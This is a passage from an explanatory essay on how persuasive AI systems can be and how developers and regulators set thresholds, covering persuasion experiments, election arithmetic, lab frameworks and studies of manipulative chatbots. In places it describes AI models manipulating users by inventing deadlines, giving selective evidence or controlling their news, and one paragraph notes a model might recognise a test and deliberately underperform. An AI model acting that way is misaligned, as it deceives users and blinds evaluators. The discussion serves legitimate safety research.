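Exceptional individuals are harder to assess. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true abilities of persuaders within a group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. They calculated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. If debaters' abilities follow a bell curve with that spread around their average of 8.3 points, the best of a million debaters would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, at roughly

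8.3 + 4.9 × 0.7 ≈ 11.7 points

This is still below the AI's 13.9. But the calculation assumes that the bell curve holds far beyond the people tested, and a one-in-a-million politician could be far more persuasive than the curve predicts. Without that assumption, finding no superior persuader among 275 people shows only that at most about one in 90 such people is superior, even if the study had measured everyone perfectly.

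Even if every human persuader has a modest average effect, an AI that combines their strengths could do much better. Suppose one persuader moves half the population by 20 points and the other half not at all, and a second does the reverse. Each has an average effect of 10 points. An AI that could imitate both, and knew which to imitate for each person, would move everyone by 20 points.

The data so far give this argument little support. Telling a model about a participant's opinion and background added only 0.4 points, and the gain should be large if the argument is right. However, a few survey answers may not reveal which persuader would suit someone. A system with years of private conversations might work it out, or it might test arguments on a simulation of the person and use the one that worked best.

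Nobody has published an attempt to train an AI system to persuade people on a very large scale. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay participants for 5 million hours, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a question about the participant's opinion. The reward model in the British experiments learned from 56,283 conversations, about one five-hundredth as many. This gap is a good reason not to treat present results as close to a limit. Training on that scale might still achieve less than its size suggests, because a system that learns from answers given right after a conversation could become very good at producing agreement that fades by the next morning.

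### What small election effects can rule out

Sceptics often infer a low ceiling from the small effects of campaigns on election results. The inference fails unless one knows how many people received the message. All of these combinations move a national vote by half a percentage point:

| Share of voters who talk to the AI | Average effect on those voters (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 |
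| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.5% | 100 |

In the last row, every person who talks to the AI switches to its candidate, yet the election result is the same as in the first row, where the AI persuades almost nobody.

Election data can limit the effect per person when exposure is high:

largest possible average effect = largest national shift the data allow ÷ share of voters exposed

In the earlier polling example, a national shift of 2.9 points required an effect of about 14 points on the 21% who consult AI. If only 2% consulted it, the required effect would be 145 points, more than if every one of them switched, so the election result could not put a ceiling on the effect. The formula also gives only the net effect, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

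Field experiments on canvassing avoid the exposure problem because researchers know whom the canvassers reached. These experiments set an upper bound of about 1.7 percentage points for late contact in a general election, but the bound applies to the average effect of the canvassers studied, and a better persuader might exceed it with the same voters.

### What the experiments leave out

The conditions that could push the ceiling up are mostly the ones researchers have tested least.

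**Months of contact.** If each conversation adds the same amount, and the same share of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the effect just after a conversation eventually levels off at

total effect = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share surviving)

If each weekly conversation shifts someone's view by 2 points and 60% of the accumulated shift survives each week, the total approaches 5 points. If 90% survives, it approaches 20. The total therefore depends heavily on how quickly people forget. But later conversations may add less, because the persuader runs out of new arguments. In the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion, participants who probably heard the argument more often didn't shift their views any further. That chatbot had instructions to wait for a natural opening, so the experiment didn't test a more insistent companion.

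**Trust, voice and video.** The British contest tested only text conversations with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. They cite the small advantage of video over text mentioned earlier, as well as research in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Those studies didn't test a voice that someone had talked to every evening for a year.

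**Control of other information.** In an experiment, the persuader controls about 15 minutes of the participant's day. An assistant that summarises someone's news, messages and search results could control far more of the information they see. When the café owner asks it for the case against a higher minimum wage, it might give her the weakest version. She might then check with a colleague who was briefed by the same assistant, and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This would undermine the vigilance that Mercier describes, because people need separate sources to compare. In the experiments so far, participants could get their other information wherever they liked, but researchers could test a mild version of this control by randomly varying which arguments an assistant includes in its summaries.

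An average effect can hide a small number of highly susceptible people. Suppose a conversation moves 99% of people by 12 points and the other 1% by 80. The average is 12.7 points, and an experiment with 1,000 people per group couldn't distinguish this population from one in which everybody moves by 12. If only one person in a thousand is that susceptible, a group of 1,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them.

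Researchers could look for these people by comparing how many participants in the treatment and control groups shift their views by a very large amount. If 0.5% of the control group move by more than 50 points through carelessness or chance, detecting an extra 1% of participants in the treatment group takes about 1,600 people per group. Detecting an extra 0.1% takes about 86,000 per group, but 0.1% of 300 million chatbot users is 300,000 people.

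*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites people who died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. Individual cases can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and some of the hundreds of millions of users will be in crisis whatever they talk to. But paid opinion surveys would almost certainly miss such effects if they exist, because they recruit few people in crisis, the conversations are short, and no ethics committee would let a persuader try to cause such harm. *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion*, a forum post about chatbots that seem to draw some users into harmful relationships, argues that more contact gives an AI more opportunities to persuade. This is plausible but has not been measured.

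A test may underestimate a model's persuasive power if the model refuses part of the task, adds balance nobody asked for, or has the wrong instructions. GPT-5's effect nearly halved when Chen and colleagues told it to use facts, so a test with only that instruction would have badly underestimated it. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would produce the same kind of error, and it would be harder to spot. The measured effect would still be a valid lower bound, but a less informative one. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reading transcripts for refusals, trying many instructions, and testing a version of the model without refusal training.

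### Limits that the evidence can support

Upper limits are much easier to defend when they apply to a particular persuader or to the number of people it reaches.

| Quantity | Upper limit | What the limit covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of one AI conversation on opinions five to ten months later | 3.3 points on a 0–100 scale | The models, people and policies in the British contest |
| Extra effect of knowing a participant's survey answers | 0.6 points on a 0–100 scale | The models and details in the British experiments |
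| Effect on users' votes of eight weeks of hidden arguments | Almost 4 percentage points | A restrained assistant arguing about basic income |
| Direct effect of a campaign that talks to 1% of voters | 1 percentage point of vote share | Every possible persuader |

The first three are the upper ends of 95% intervals, and a different system could exceed them. The last is arithmetic, because a campaign that talks to one voter in a hundred can't directly change the votes of the other 99. Those it persuades might persuade their friends, but that second step would also involve small numbers. For a campaign that has to win each voter's attention, the number of voters it reaches is therefore a firmer limit than how far each one can be persuaded.

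Reading speed also puts a rough limit on how much AI can gain by writing more. Techdirt expects AI to become more persuasive because its advantage comes from knowledge and speed, which are both improving. But people aren't reading any faster. In the British contest, six replies of 294 words came to about 1,800 words in 14 minutes. An adult who reads 240 words a minute could read nearly 3,400 in that time, if they did nothing else. At the 2.6 points per doubling of factual claims estimated from the contest, filling all of that time would add only about 2.4 points. This doesn't limit how much better the claims could get, or how many a model could fit into each sentence. But it suggests that writing more, which seems to explain much of AI's current lead, would add little further persuasion in a chat of that length.

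### A study that would tighten a limit

No experiment can test every persuader, but researchers could search much harder than they have for more persuasive ones and report how much persuasion increases as they search. They would first need to fix the conditions, for example a 30-minute text conversation with a British adult about a little-known local planning proposal. Few participants would start near the end of the opinion scale, so it could register large changes in their views.

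In the first round, the researchers would try a hundred persuaders, including models trained on earlier conversations, models with unusual instructions, and skilled people working with an AI. They would retest the best few on new participants to remove the winner's curse. The next round would try a thousand persuaders, with a prize for any outside team that beat the current champion, so that the result didn't depend on one group's ideas. After each round, the researchers would compare the new champion with the old one in a preregistered experiment. With a good opening question, about 5,100 people per group would usually be enough to rule out a gain of 1 point if the new champion was no better. At £12 an hour, paying the participants would cost about £61,000 per comparison.

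If researchers expanded the search tenfold twice and gained less than a point each time, that would be decent evidence that the ceiling under those conditions was close. A completely new approach could still do better, as conversation did after bigger models had stopped improving single messages. A large gain in the last round would show that the previous best result had been far below the limit.

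Researchers could run the same design for six months with an AI companion that pursues a harmless goal, such as getting people to take up birdwatching, and with participants who have consented to some form of persuasion. This would show whether effects build up over time and how much they vary between people. The experiment couldn't ethically include the conditions that worry people most, in which the persuader cuts someone off from other sources of information or singles out those least able to resist. To study those conditions, researchers will have to rely on cases that arise outside experiments, without a chosen control group.

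## How do AI developers and regulators decide that a system is too persuasive?

A developer deciding whether to release a model only needs to know whether the model is more persuasive than the developer will accept without extra safeguards. If the limit is an average shift of 10 points on a 0–100 scale, a trial that finds a shift of 13, with a confidence interval from 12 to 14, is enough to show that the model exceeds it, even if the ceiling on persuasion is unknown.

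A low result is much less conclusive, because someone who wants to misuse the model might find better instructions or train it further. In the large British experiments, the conversations expected to work best moved opinions about 1.7 times as far as the average one. A developer that expects a similar gap and tests a model with ordinary instructions should start to worry at about 6 points (10 ÷ 1.7). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, staff treat any single test of a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

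### What the rules say

In the first version of that framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness a medium risk (Cheng and You, 2025, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*).

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. It now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. Severity is a likely one, since someone could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying property. OpenAI instead bans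 the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company may now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

Regulation seems to have made OpenAI address persuasion again. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet a Californian law and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI defines capability tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

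By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach such a level. But Google calls the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't tell how large an effect would count. The company recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

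Anthropic's 2024 test of written arguments was research and didn't set a level of persuasiveness at which the company would hold a model back.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that moved opinions by 20 points would therefore not violate Article 5 through its persuasiveness alone. The EU's code of practice also defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

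### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to think it over. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. The minimum-wage chatbot is persuading the café owner rationally if it shows her studies of earlier increases, but manipulating her if it invents a deadline to hurry her or plays on a fear that her staff despise her.

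On this view, manipulation always does some harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for herself. Akbulut and colleagues call this "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for her, so a lie that fails to convince her does only process harm.

Many real conversations fall between the two kinds. A chatbot that cites only the studies on one side tells no lies, but it misleads the café owner if she assumes it has looked at all of them. The persuasive models in the British experiments also mixed true and false claims, often without being told to deceive. Anyone writing a rule against manipulation therefore has to decide whether it covers selective evidence and careless errors, which may be much more common than deliberate tricks.

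### Testing without participants

People's ratings of arguments are cheap to collect but predict persuasion poorly. AI ratings are cheaper still but may be no better. Cheng and You report that the model's scores in Anthropic's study matched human judgements poorly.

Another method is a game in which one model tries to change another's mind. Cheng and You based theirs on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about how someone who controls information can influence a listener who reasons perfectly. Suppose the café owner will support the increase if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it would cost few jobs, and she starts at 30%. A campaign pays for a study that always reports "few jobs lost" when that is true, and also reports it three times out of seven when it is false. The chance of a favourable report is

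0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

If she reads one, the chance it is right is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%, which is just enough to win her support. The campaign therefore succeeds 60% of the time, even though she knows exactly how the study works. No other study design could do better, so the theory puts the ceiling at 60%, but only for a perfect reasoner with these starting beliefs.

In the game, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters played the listener. To check that its behaviour was plausible, Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 transcripts, and on the whole these readers judged that the model had changed its mind in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This check is weak because people don't necessarily change their minds as much as an observer would find reasonable. The same problem affects Cheng and You's finding that training a model with only 3 billion parameters made it about as persuasive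 as much larger ones. The gain carried over to other AI listeners but wasn't tested on people.

### When an AI plays the voter

The July 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, provides a much better check. The lab's researchers had AI models talk to 8,913 people about nine controversial topics, such as nuclear power and gene editing of unborn babies. Each model tried to move people towards the opposite side of a 1-to-10 opinion scale. The researchers then repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o4-mini playing the participants, using starting opinions with the same distribution as those of the real participants.

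| Model doing the persuading | Success with people | Success with the simulated voter | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | 93.7% | 30.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% | 28.2 |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% | 14.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% | 19.2 |
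| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% | 46.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% | 8.0 |

The simulated voter was easier to persuade than people were, and the researchers warn against using it as a direct stand-in for them. They still see potential in the method because the two sets of results follow a similar trend, and they suggest correcting for the difference. But subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't work, because the difference ranges from 0.4 to 46 points. The models also rank differently, with GPT-4o second most successful with the simulated voter and second least successful with people. Across the nine models, the two success rates correlate at about 0.5, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 0.9.

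Even the success rates with people are hard to interpret. Any move towards the target counts as a success, even a single step, and the researchers describe no control group. The design also favours the persuader, because someone who starts at 1 can't move further from the target. Suppose 30% of people would change their answer without hearing any argument, and two thirds of those changes would be towards the target. A chatbot that did nothing would then have a 20% success rate. In the experiment, about 15% of people moved away from the target after talking to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 28% after talking to Qwen.

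The reported average shifts, of about two steps, don't solve the problem, because they probably leave out everyone who didn't move, and perhaps those who moved the wrong way. For Qwen, the average is 1.83 steps with a standard deviation of 1.42. If 28% of people moved the wrong way and 31% didn't move, an average that high over all participants would require a standard deviation of at least 2.8.

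The researchers proposed a success rate of 60% as a "yellow line", above which a model needs safety reviews and perhaps restrictions. Only Claude 4 Sonnet crossed it in tests with people, while eight of the ten models tested on the simulated voter did. The researchers based the line on their results rather than on any amount of harm. They also have a "red line" for severe mass manipulation, but they acknowledge that a single short conversation can't show whether a model has crossed it.

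The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested ten newer models only on a simulated voter. The models succeeded in 82–99% of conversations about attitudes and 65–94% of those about how to vote on a ballot measure. ByteDance's Doubao model had the lowest score on attitudes and the highest on votes. The paper concludes that newer models are much more persuasive than older ones, but without a new trial on people, the results support that conclusion only for persuading other AI models.

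The researchers attribute the high scores partly to training that teaches models to please their users. When they trained two Qwen models to resist persuasion, the models' average opinion shifts fell by 62% and 49%, so the score depends heavily on which model is being persuaded. Simulated voters could still help developers choose which instructions to test on people, and they provide direct evidence about a separate risk, that AI agents will persuade one another.

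### Measuring harm as well as movement

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. The control group read information cards that favoured one side. Google used the same methods to test Gemini 3 Pro.

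Comparing either chatbot with the cards shows how much more persuasive it was than a one-sided text. The difference between the two chatbots shows what the manipulative tactics added. The studies also measured behaviour by giving participants two further choices, one involving money, after they reported their beliefs.

The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, but the count did not consistently predict how much the model influenced people, so developers cannot rely on counting tactics in transcripts to assess a model. The results also differed between countries and subjects. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that the AI had the least success on health and that success in one area did not predict success in another. A model that passes a test about investments could therefore still fail one about elections.

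A chatbot can change people's choices without harming them. Suppose 20% of people left alone choose an investment fund that costs £30 a year more than an equally good one. A chatbot that raises this share to 40% costs the average person £6 a year. One that lowers it to zero changes just as many choices but saves the average person £6 a year. Both would get the same score on a test that measured only how many choices changed. If the helpful chatbot succeeded by inventing a scandal at the expensive fund, it would still do process harm, which researchers would have to look for in the transcripts.

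This approach works where people agree on what a bad outcome is, as with wasted money or wrong answers in a quiz. It is much harder to apply to a vote. Researchers could tell participants afterwards about the chatbot's hidden goal and false claims, then ask whether they stand by their choice. Many who changed their minds back would presumably feel manipulated. Researchers also can't ethically cause the "significant harm" in the AI Act deliberately, so they have to infer it from small losses.

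### A fixed limit or a limit on reach?

A fixed threshold is useful because a company can commit to it before seeing the results. Without one, the company can more easily explain away a warning, as when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. A threshold also works for models that anyone can download, which the developer can't monitor or recall after release.

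The argument against a fixed threshold is that the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it and how many people it reaches. Google considers the size of a release when it judges the remaining risk. Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, makes sense for catching people who use its models to run propaganda campaigns. It would be less useful if the assistant itself were gradually shifting its users' opinions, because no single account would look suspicious.

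A regulator could combine the two approaches by limiting the number of people whose opinions a system changes. If the limit were 100,000 people, a campaign tool that reached a million would be allowed to change the minds of up to 10% of them, while an assistant with 100 million users would be allowed to change only 0.1%. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the 10-point effect takes about 400 people per group, which a developer could easily recruit before release, but detecting the 0.1-point effect would take almost 4 million per group. No developer could recruit that many people for a trial, though a company with 100 million users could run the test on them after release.
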